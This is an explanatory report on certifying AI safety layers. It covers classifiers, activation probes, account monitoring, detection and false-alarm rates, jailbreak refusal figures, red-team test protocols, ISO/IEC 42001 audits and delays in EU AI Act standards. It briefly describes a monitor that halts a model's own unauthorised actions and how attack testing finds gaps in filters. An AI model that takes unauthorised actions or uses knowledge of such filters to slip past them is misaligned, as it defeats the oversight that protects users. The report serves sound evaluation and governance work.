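# Certifying AI safety layers: technical standards and process audits

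## What is an AI safety layer, and what does it mean to certify one?

An AI safety layer is a component that a developer adds to or around an AI model to prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour. A typical layer is a filter, a second and usually smaller model that reads users' messages or the main model's replies and labels them as allowed or not allowed. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now use several such layers in each product. To certify a layer, an independent party would have to state in writing that the layer meets requirements set in advance. Certificates for AI already exist, but most cover how a company runs itself, which does not guarantee that its filters work.

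### One request, five safeguards

Suppose a user uploads a compiled program (the machine-readable version, without the source code its programmers wrote) and asks a chatbot to look for security holes in it. The user might be an attacker, or might be defending a system whose supplier never provided the source code. The chatbot is a composite. Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier labs, both describe most of its parts, but neither arranges them in exactly this way.

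The request first reaches an *input classifier*, a model that labels it as allowed or not allowed. The classifier sees only the request, because the main model has not yet started its reply. If the label is "not allowed", the system can stop there. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built one classifier for requests and another for replies. They trained both from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, one version of which dealt with chemical weapons.

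The main model may still refuse a request that gets past the input classifier, because developers train their models to turn down certain kinds of help. These *trained refusals* can draw on the whole conversation. They are not a separate component, so developers can't remove them and test them alone. Developers can instead test the model with every other safeguard switched off, as OpenAI did for the disallowed-content tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around safeguards), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had released Sol only two months before Astra, and a model that lets through two in five such requests clearly needs other safeguards.

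While a model composes its reply, it computes internal numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text, and it takes little extra computation because the model produces them anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for signs of harmful cyber use and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model. The probe's verdict and the second model's together determine whether to block. The user with the compiled program would probably be blocked here, because Anthropic lets Opus 5 users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, which it says attackers are more likely to need to search. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to ask, and security professionals can apply through its verification programme to have blocks lifted.

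An *output classifier* reads the reply as the model produces it. If it reads only the reply, it can miss harmful passages that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which reads each new stretch of the reply together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. The difference is in the expected direction, but two findings are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the two set-ups protected different models.

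Products respond to a flag in different ways. OpenAI explains in its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that in higher-risk cases the system may pause the reply while a larger model reviews the conversation, and that it withholds the reply if it fails the review. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which may still answer it, and tells the user about the switch (The Hacker News, 2026).

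The last layer, *account monitoring*, works across conversations. It usually acts too late to stop a first bad answer, but it can detect a pattern that no single message reveals, and a flag can lead to a review of the whole account. It can also change how the other layers respond. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same upload, with the same words, may therefore succeed on one account and fail on another.

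OpenAI runs another monitor that checks Astra's own reasoning and actions and halts work that looks unauthorised, even when the user has done nothing wrong. This monitor is also a safety layer, though it has to detect what the model does wrong rather than what the user does wrong.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a classifier sorts what it reads. The *detection rate* (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful items that it flags. The *false alarm rate* (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Here are invented counts for 10,000 requests:

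| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. More than half of the 189 flags fall on harmless requests, even though both rates look good, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

A classifier's detection rate and false-positive rate need to be read together. A classifier normally produces a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which content is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, and a filter that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the cut-offs so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then compared how well the systems resisted attack.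 OpenAI, by contrast, announced that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A more accurate classifier would have that effect, but so would the old classifier with a lower cut-off, and OpenAI warns of friction for benign users.

The figures that developers publish often only approximate the two rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial alongside the real product. Both figures include correct flags as well as false alarms, so they come close to a false alarm rate only if nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. That assumption seems fair for chemical weapons but weaker for rude language, for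 example. For detection, OpenAI reports an "early" recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) working on six new tasks about biological threats, but it gives no false alarm rate with it.

These rates can also change with the definition of "harmful" and the component being measured, even if the system gets no better or worse at detecting harm. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 blocked vulnerability hunting in source code, but those for Opus 5 permit it, so flagging such a request counted as a detection under the first policy and counts as a false alarm under the second. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first classifier that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. A 10% flag rate would ruin the product if every flagged request were blocked, but at this first stage a flag only leads to a second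 check, which takes some computing time and which users never notice.

### Standard, test method, audit, certificate, accreditation

A buyer told that a chatbot is "certified" needs to know what was examined and against which requirements. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils stated requirements. The object can be a product, a process, an organisation, a person or a claim. For a chatbot, it might be one classifier, the whole stack, or the company behind it.

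A *standard* is a document that states requirements, which can be general or detailed. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, such as "The company shall monitor its product for misuse". A technical standard sets requirements for measured properties, such as "the filter shall flag at least 95 of the 100 prompts in this set", or for how to measure them.

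A *test method* is a procedure for determining some characteristic of the object, such as the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues. Testers look for a single strategy that gets answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models then grade each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. Another team could follow those steps and get a comparable number. But the protocol doesn't specify how many successful attacks would make the system as a whole fail, so the result can't be used to decide whether the system passes.

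An *audit* is a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set in advance. ISO/IEC list management systems, processes, products and services as possible objects of an audit, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the auditor examined the filter itself. In a process audit, the auditor checks whether the organisation has the required procedures and follows them.

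A *certificate* is a written statement from a third party that the object meets the requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user. A company's statement about its own product is called a "declaration", even if an outside consultant working under the company's control makes it. Most of the evidence in this section comes from developers reporting on their own systems. It may be accurate, but it could not support a certificate as it stands. A certificate also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers. Certifiers keep it valid by repeating their checks, and they can suspend or withdraw it. This matters for products whose makers adjust cut-offs and retrain classifiers after launch, as OpenAI says it will for Astra.

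*Accreditation* is a formal statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. It applies to the firm that certifies a chatbot, not to the chatbot itself.

### Which rules bind the certifier

Certifiers must themselves follow standards, which limit what they can claim in a certificate. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes this system as five levels. Level 1 consists of the accreditation bodies, which follow ISO/IEC 17011. Level 2 covers the activities for which they grant accreditation, such as testing, inspection and certification. Level 3 contains the general rules for carrying out an assessment, and level 4 adds rules for particular fields. Level 5 is the object being assessed, along with the standard or law it has to satisfy.

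ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier accredited under it has shown that it can judge how organisations run themselves, but not that it can measure how well a filter works. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules on the competence of its auditors. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes 42001 as covering roles, risk processes and continuous improvement. The American standards institute ANSI says that management-system standards in general provide assurance that an organisation's goals are appropriate and that it will achieve them. Such a certificate might bear indirectly on the filter if the company's goals include a low rate of missed attacks, but the company decides whether to set that goal.

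Certifiers of products, processes and services work under ISO/IEC 17065, which CEN and CENELEC identify as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of "high-risk" AI systems under the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to what a buyer of a safety layer would want, because the product itself is certified and the certifier can draw on laboratory tests. But ISO/IEC 17065 governs how the certifier behaves and sets no detection rate for chatbot filters. That rate has to come from a scheme, a set of rules that names the objects to be certified, the requirements and the method of assessment. A chatbot scheme that required only good documentation could produce a valid product certificate without anyone measuring how well the filter works.

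Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025. They report a measured result and add a pass or fail only if the customer requests one. The laboratory must then apply a decision rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account, as the accreditation body PJLA explains in *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026). Suppose a filter needs a detection rate of 90% to pass, and the laboratory measures 91% with an uncertainty of two percentage points either way. Whether the filter passes depends on the rule, so the laboratory and its customer need to agree on the rule before anyone sees the result.

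A chatbot company could hold all three kinds of document at once. A management-system certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 would show a buyer that the company has the procedures the standard requires for its AI work and follows them. A product certificate would show that the chatbot, in the version and configuration named in the scope, met the requirements of a particular scheme, which could be strict or lax. A laboratory's test report would show what shares of the harmful and harmless prompts in a given set the filter flagged on the day of the test.

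## What does a process audit check, and what does passing one show?

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international management-system standard for AI. Several standards bodies have adopted the text unchanged, including Australia's in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, and the European body CEN in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards, which sells standards documents. To check a company against the standard, an auditor reads its documents and records and interviews its staff. The standard does not require the auditor to test the company's chatbot by sending it prompts. Passing shows that the company follows its own rules for AI work, but the company largely decides how strict those rules are.

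### What the company has to do

The full text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements start at clause 4. The table's right-hand column gives invented examples for a team that runs a chatbot's filters.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What that could mean for a filter |
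|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whose expectations matter, and which activities the system covers | Decide whether the filter team falls inside the boundary |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name the manager who answers for misuse |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Decide how many missed attacks are tolerable |
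| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Keep evidence that the people who tune the filter know how |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and control changes | Review each change of cut-off |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Choose what to measure, audit itself, report to top management | Track the detection rate, if the company has chosen to |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Find out how an attack got through |

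Clause 6 matters most for a filter. The company first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then estimates the likelihood of each risk and the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the results with those criteria. It chooses how to treat the risks that need treatment, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The clause gives no numbers for any of this, and it requires the company's objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". But the company can't ignore attackers altogether, because its impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

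Annex A then lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk, under nine headings, including policies, staffing, data, suppliers and the AI system's life cycle. Twenty-five of them require the organisation to document something. None sets a minimum level of performance for an AI system or mentions input or output classifiers, although a company can add its own control requiring such classifiers.

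In a *statement of applicability*, the company lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. It may leave out a control from Annex A if it finds no need for it in its own risk assessment. Annex A states that organisations need not use all its controls, although Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, lists compliance with 38 controls among the certification requirements. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have committed to different controls, so a buyer who wants to know what an auditor looked at needs the statement as well as the certificate.

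### From first visit to renewal

Sigman audits for Schellman, a firm that sells these certifications, and describes a sequence that ISO/IEC 17021 prescribes for management systems in general. In stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor mostly reads, to see how the company has designed its system and whether it is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, which takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes at work and collects evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The company has to deal with any *nonconformities*, or requirements it has failed to meet, before it receives the certificate.

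The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and checks only a sample of the Annex A controls. A full audit follows in year four. If the control on testing falls outside both samples, it could go unexamined between full audits. With releases as close together as those of Sol and Astra, a developer could replace many models and their filters before a single certificate expires.

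The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" may be one department of a larger company. It adds that a new company may be able to be certified before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable procedures, policies and governance structures are in place. Such a company would have little or no record of how its safeguards perform in use, but its certificate could still be valid because the audit examines the management system.

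ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for auditors, dates from 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists accreditation bodies among the users of these rules, along with audit teams that need guidance on AI-specific competence, audit planning (including remote audits) and documentation. According to Sigman, the accreditation body watches the certifier carry out an audit, reviews the certifier's methods and the competence of its teams, and repeats the process every year. He advises companies to insist on an accredited certifier, and recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with a certificate before ISO and IEC had published the standard.

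### One control, followed through an audit

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it serves its intended purpose). The company has to define and document its measures for both and specify "criteria for their use", which, read literally, means criteria for when and how to run the tests. The pass mark is in the next control, A.6.2.5, under which the company ensures that "appropriate requirements", which it also writes, are met before deployment.

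Alder, an invented company, has a chatbot with a filter for requests about weapons. Alder's procedure is to run the filter on 200 harmful prompts that its own staff wrote two years ago. If the filter flags at least 140 (70%), Alder can release the new version.

In stage 1 the auditor sees that Alder's statement of applicability includes A.6.2.4, reads the procedure, and checks that it names who runs the test and who approves the release. In stage 2 the auditor picks two recent versions and asks for their records. The March version flagged 148 prompts and was released. The June version flagged only 131, so the engineer on duty stopped the release. The team retrained the filter, ran the test again with 144 prompts flagged, and noted the cause of the drop. The auditor interviews the engineer, whose account matches the file, and finds that Alder conforms, based on evidence that is about as strong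 as audit evidence gets.

A second invented company, Birch, pays outside attackers to write new prompts for every version and requires its filter to flag 95% of them. One version reached 93%, but the team released it anyway because the launch date was close, and nobody recorded who had agreed to the exception. The auditor reports a nonconformity. Alder has the cleaner audit, even though its filter missed more than a quarter of some old, familiar attacks and Birch's missed 7% of new, skilled ones. Birch could resolve the nonconformity by enforcing its 95% rule or, if its risk assessment supported the change, by lowering the threshold to 90%.

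An auditor can examine the file quite closely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the usual order of work for an audit against fixed criteria. The auditor reviews the documents the company submits, asks for more documents or interviews where they fall short, and forms an initial opinion. The auditor then determines whether the evidence is truthful and takes that into account in the final opinion. In Alder's case, this second step would catch a forged test record but not a test that is too easy, because a company can report an easy test truthfully.

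A determined auditor does have grounds to challenge an ineffective control. Clause 9.1 calls for measurement methods that ensure valid results, and an auditor could argue that results from two-year-old prompts are no longer valid. Clause 8.1 requires the company to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they aren't, and clause 8.3 requires it to verify that its risk treatments work. The standard's definitions include the warning that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". If Alder's logs showed attackers getting past the filter every day and Alder had done nothing, an auditor could write that up under several clauses.

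*Interrelated standards*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, interprets A.6.2.4 in much the same way. On this reading, the control governs how the company manages its testing but also constrains the product, and that constraint may be very lax or stringent depending on the application. Whether an auditor notices that Alder's prompts are stale depends on how much the auditor knows about attacks on chatbots. The AIQI Consortium says technical experts may support auditors on such questions, and for a safety filter, such an expert probably matters more than an extra day of interviews.

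### The NIST framework

Many organisations also use the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US government's standards agency, released in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: Govern (policies and roles), Map (context and possible harms), Measure, and Manage. NIST has published a table matching the framework's items to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and they overlap extensively. For example, the item on documenting test sets and metrics corresponds to the ISO guidance on verification and validation. Some of the NIST wording is more ambitious. Under one Measure item, a system should be "demonstrated to be safe", with no more remaining risk than the organisation tolerates. But under a Map item, the organisation decides how much risk it tolerates, so here too it sets its own standard. Nobody can be certified against the framework, because NIST wrote it as voluntary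 guidance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls it outcome-based rather than prescriptive, meaning that it describes results to aim for and leaves organisations to work out how to achieve them. ISO/IEC 42001 is written as requirements that an organisation "shall" meet, so a certifier has something definite to check.

### When the documented figure is true but not enough

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) shows on a small scale how a correct record can hide a fault. The three researchers, based in Austria, assessed a model that recognises facial expressions for an interactive film whose story changes with the viewer's emotions. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire about the AI system itself, so it includes more technical questions than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit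 would, but it still relies mainly on documentation.

The documentation for the first version reported an accuracy of about 54% in choosing among four emotions, roughly twice what guessing would achieve if the four were equally common. When the team tested the model itself, it gave its chosen answer a confidence of only about 27%, close to the 25% that a model unable to distinguish the emotions would give each one. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38. The maximum for four options is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

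The team concluded that the model was not dependable. That may be a little harsh, since a model that is right 54% of the time at 27% confidence is underconfident. But its confidence scores were nearly useless for telling good answers from bad ones, and the accuracy figure could not have revealed this. The same fault would be a problem in a safety filter, because when scores are bunched so closely together, a tiny change in the cut-off could flip a large share of the labels.

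The researchers then rebuilt the model and assessed it again. Accuracy rose to 68%, above a minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. The researchers had found no further training data for this group and accepted the gap because older people are not the main audience for the film. They add that the gap would have to be resolved before the model could be certified for other uses. Their decision is reasonable for an art installation, and is a good argument for letting an organisation set criteria to suit its own circumstances, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. It also shows why a reader of the certificate needs to see the criteria. The researchers built the model, judged which gaps were acceptable and awarded the pass. An outside auditor would have removed one conflict of interest, but under ISO/IEC 42001 the company would still have decided how large a gap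 to accept.

### The Cruise incident, re-read as an audit

In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a pre-programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian, and the remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre was complete. Investigators later also found fault with Cruise's internal communication and its reporting of the incident.

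Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, used this incident to conduct a mock audit of Cruise against ISO/IEC 42001. They had divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions, each about one obligation, and could answer 51 from the public record. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities and one was a conformity. The other 108 questions remained open because public reports about a crash contain little about a company's routine paperwork.

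An ordinary audit would report only that list of findings, sorted by clause and severity. For each finding, Surve and colleagues also recorded which part of the system it concerned, such as sensing, decision-making, human supervision or company governance. They scored the underlying practice from 0 to 4 on five scales, including how well the company monitored it and whether the company learned from failures. Fixed rules then produced a target level and a recommended action.

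Two findings show what this adds. One falls under clause 7.4, on communication, and the other under clause 8.1, on operational control. Both are major nonconformities, so they look equally serious in the plain list, and a reader might send both to the compliance department. In the enriched version, the communication finding belongs to company governance, where monitoring is the first limiting weakness, and the remedy is controls on disclosure and accountability. The operational control finding belongs to the driving software and concerns the decision to pull over after a collision instead of staying put. Engineers would have to revalidate the control logic and add a safe fallback. Other findings concern the perception system and whether remote staff had the time and authority to keep the car still.

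The exercise is useful for sorting failures, but it can't show that an audit would have prevented the crash. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that their findings match the known causes partly because they took their answers from the same reports that explain what went wrong. An auditor who visited Cruise a month before the crash would have had the internal documents but no crash to guide the questions. The software failed in a situation its designers had not anticipated. A company's own test criteria are likely to omit such situations, and an audit that accepts those criteria would omit them too.

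The team also invented a company, Meridian Robotics, which runs a fleet of mobile robots, and wrote a full set of management documents for it. This time they could answer all 159 questions. Meridian conformed on 143 of them, or 89.9%. Of those 143 practices, only 49 (34.3%) reached the level that Surve and colleagues call high assurance, which requires good average scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These results are weak evidence about real companies, because the same team wrote the documents, designed the scoring system and assigned the scores. A low score also means only that the evidence was thin, not that a safeguard failed.

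Meridian's statement of applicability listed some controls as implemented although there was no evidence that anyone used them. Nobody monitored how well its AI models performed in service. The company had also left the network that carried stop commands to the robots outside the scope of its management system. The plain conformity check found seven major nonconformities across governance, perception, communications and decision-making. By Sigman's account of the process, Meridian could not have been certified until it dealt with them. So an audit of documents and procedures can uncover serious technical weaknesses, at least where the company's own documents contradict each other or have an obvious gap.

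Comparing real certified companies against independent tests of their AI systems would settle the matter. Surve and colleagues leave this to future work. For a safety layer, the same outside team would attack the filters of companies with and without the certificate, then check whether the certified companies' filters resist the attacks better.

### What a filter score leaves out

A company can change a filter's cut-off the day after a laboratory measures its detection rate. Clause 8.1 requires the company to control planned changes to its operations and to review the consequences of unintended ones. No outside laboratory could retest a filter after every adjustment, but an auditor can check that the company does so itself, and can ask to see what happened the last time a retrained filter performed worse. The company has little guidance on how large a drop in performance it may accept. The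 AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses whether a model's performance stays consistent through retraining.

A score also doesn't measure staffing. Someone has to read the conversations a filter flags, decide whether to suspend an account, and notice when the flags suddenly stop. A filter that only sends alerts achieves little, even with an excellent detection rate, if nobody qualified is on duty to read them. Clause 7.2 requires the company to determine what skills the people doing this work need and to keep evidence that they have them.

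When something goes wrong, clause 10.2 requires the company to correct the problem and deal with the consequences. The company must also look for the cause, check whether the same thing has happened or could happen elsewhere, and later review whether its fix worked. Annex A adds a plan for telling users about incidents, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a process for raising concerns about the company's own conduct. The guidance on that process recommends options for anonymity and protection from reprisals. If engineers can report safely, one who knows that the company quietly switched off a filter for an important customer is a better source than any benchmark.

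AI developers traced several incidents in 2026 to misconfigured tests. The detection rate of a chatbot's filter is irrelevant to such mistakes. A rule that a second person must check the set-up before a test begins might have helped, and process auditors are trained to find out whether such a rule exists and whether people follow it. The auditor might not have known in advance to ask for this rule. After the first incident, though, clause 10.2 would have given the auditor good reason to ask whether the company had checked its other tests for the same mistake.

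Buyers have started to rely on these certificates. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001 from some suppliers whose use of AI carries high risk. A large customer can't inspect every supplier's staffing and incident records. It makes sense to have an accredited auditor inspect each supplier once for all its customers, as long as they don't take the certificate as evidence about the filter.

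The standard does let outside parties impose a stricter test. Clause 5.2 requires the company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and clause 6.2 requires its objectives to take those requirements into account. If a law set a minimum detection rate on a named test, Alder could no longer pass with its 70% on old prompts, because the auditor could hold it to the legal minimum. A customer could try to do the same by writing a minimum rate into a contract, but this is weaker because clause 4.2 lets the company decide which customer requirements its management system will address.

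## Why do most AI standards address the organisation rather than the system?

Standards committees find it easier to tell a company which procedures to have than to say how often its AI system may fail. Setting a pass mark requires a test with stable results and a decision about how many failures are acceptable. AI has few such tests, and committee members have doubted whether they should make that decision. The European Union is the best place to look for the reasons because its AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and the European Commission asked for standards on their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But the first of the requested standards to take legal effect, in October 2026, covers how providers manage quality.

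### What the Commission asked for

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is broad. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example that data must have "appropriate statistical properties", but the Act doesn't specify which properties or what values. EU product laws usually leave such details to standards.

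The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023 and amended the request in January 2025, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then defend their own method. Any pass mark in a cited standard would therefore work almost like a legal limit.

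CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts on StandICT.eu, shows that the committee planned a "trustworthiness framework" to cover five of the requested topics: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. So a lack of demand can't explain the lack of European standards for measured properties.

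### What the committee has finished

The table gives the latest recorded stage of the main drafts. It combines a July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards authorities, with later records. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. At the *enquiry* stage, national standards bodies comment on a draft and vote on it.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
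|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated 2026; German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
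| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it became applicable after the Commission cited it in October. The Act requires providers to run a quality management system, so the committee had to write a standard for one. Clause 4.4.3.1 of the October 2025 draft, available in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), allows for the missing standards by letting the provider choose how to demonstrate that it meets each legal requirement. The provider can follow a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or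 a "technical solution developed internally". The draft's example of the last option is a company that makes AI fall detectors and works out its own approach from a risk assessment.

The chosen approach still has to satisfy the law. But until a harmonised standard for accuracy exists, a provider may well write its own accuracy test and choose its own pass mark, much as the invented company Alder did under ISO/IEC 42001. Autischer and colleagues faced the same problem with their emotion recogniser, a type of system that counts as high-risk under the Act, because no harmonised standard specified how accurate it had to be.

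The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of the trustworthiness framework, and the Serbian standards institute still lists that version (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025). Its scope was "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for AI in every sector, along with a method for adapting them to particular applications. Part 2 now deals with transparency, although the German standards institute's record of it (DIN, 2026) still carries the old title. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects. Both began more than three years after the Commission's first request. The abstract for the accuracy part, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A document with that scope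 could specify how to measure and report accuracy, but it could hardly set one pass mark for both a medical scanner and an exam-marking program.

### Missed dates and the Omnibus

In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in the committee's work, expected drafts to enter public consultation "one after another" over the summer, though its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) also warned of delays. The quality-management draft went out first, on 30 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and the cybersecurity draft followed in May 2026. CEN had recorded a due date of 27 August 2025 for the cybersecurity draft.

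CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development. In October 2025 their technical board allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a final vote if the enquiry went well, and asked it to form small drafting groups from experts who were already active, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a final vote anyway, since CEN's record shows one closing on 11 June 2026.

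By then the EU had also decided to postpone the law's deadlines. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers wrote that the late standards had added to the burden on companies, as had delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

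The standards for accuracy and robustness may not be ready even by the new dates. Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to develop, which would take the two projects to August 2029, a year after the later deadline. The committee may well be faster, because it can build on its earlier joint draft and use the shortcuts.

### Are the tests good enough?

Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of testing AI models. A laboratory that measures a voltage twice expects nearly the same number, whereas an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, add that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and that small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. A standard has to describe a test precisely enough for independent laboratories to get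 similar results, while leaving room for new kinds of attack. Benchmarks also become less useful as filters improve. Once every filter on the market flags nearly all the prompts in a set, the set can't distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one, and both would pass a standard that specified it.

The existing standards reflected these difficulties. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission's Joint Research Centre studied eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. The study predates March 2024, and standards bodies have published more since.

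But variable output is a smaller obstacle if reproducibility is redefined. Bisconti and Galisai propose to define it as the stability of a measured property when conditions vary within known limits. A chatbot could word its refusals differently each time, for example, as long as it refused about the same share of requests. Testers would first fix the software versions and random seeds to get a baseline, then vary the conditions to resemble real use. They would report a confidence interval and how much the results differed between runs and between machines.

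This reason for process standards would be much weaker if measurement improved. Even now it can't fully explain them, because a committee could already require providers to measure and publish a filter's detection and false alarm rates using a specified method, without setting a pass mark for either.

### Are standards too slow?

Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that standards take about three years to write and often more than five to update. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. If a standard listed the attacks a filter had to withstand, the list would be out of date by the day it was published.

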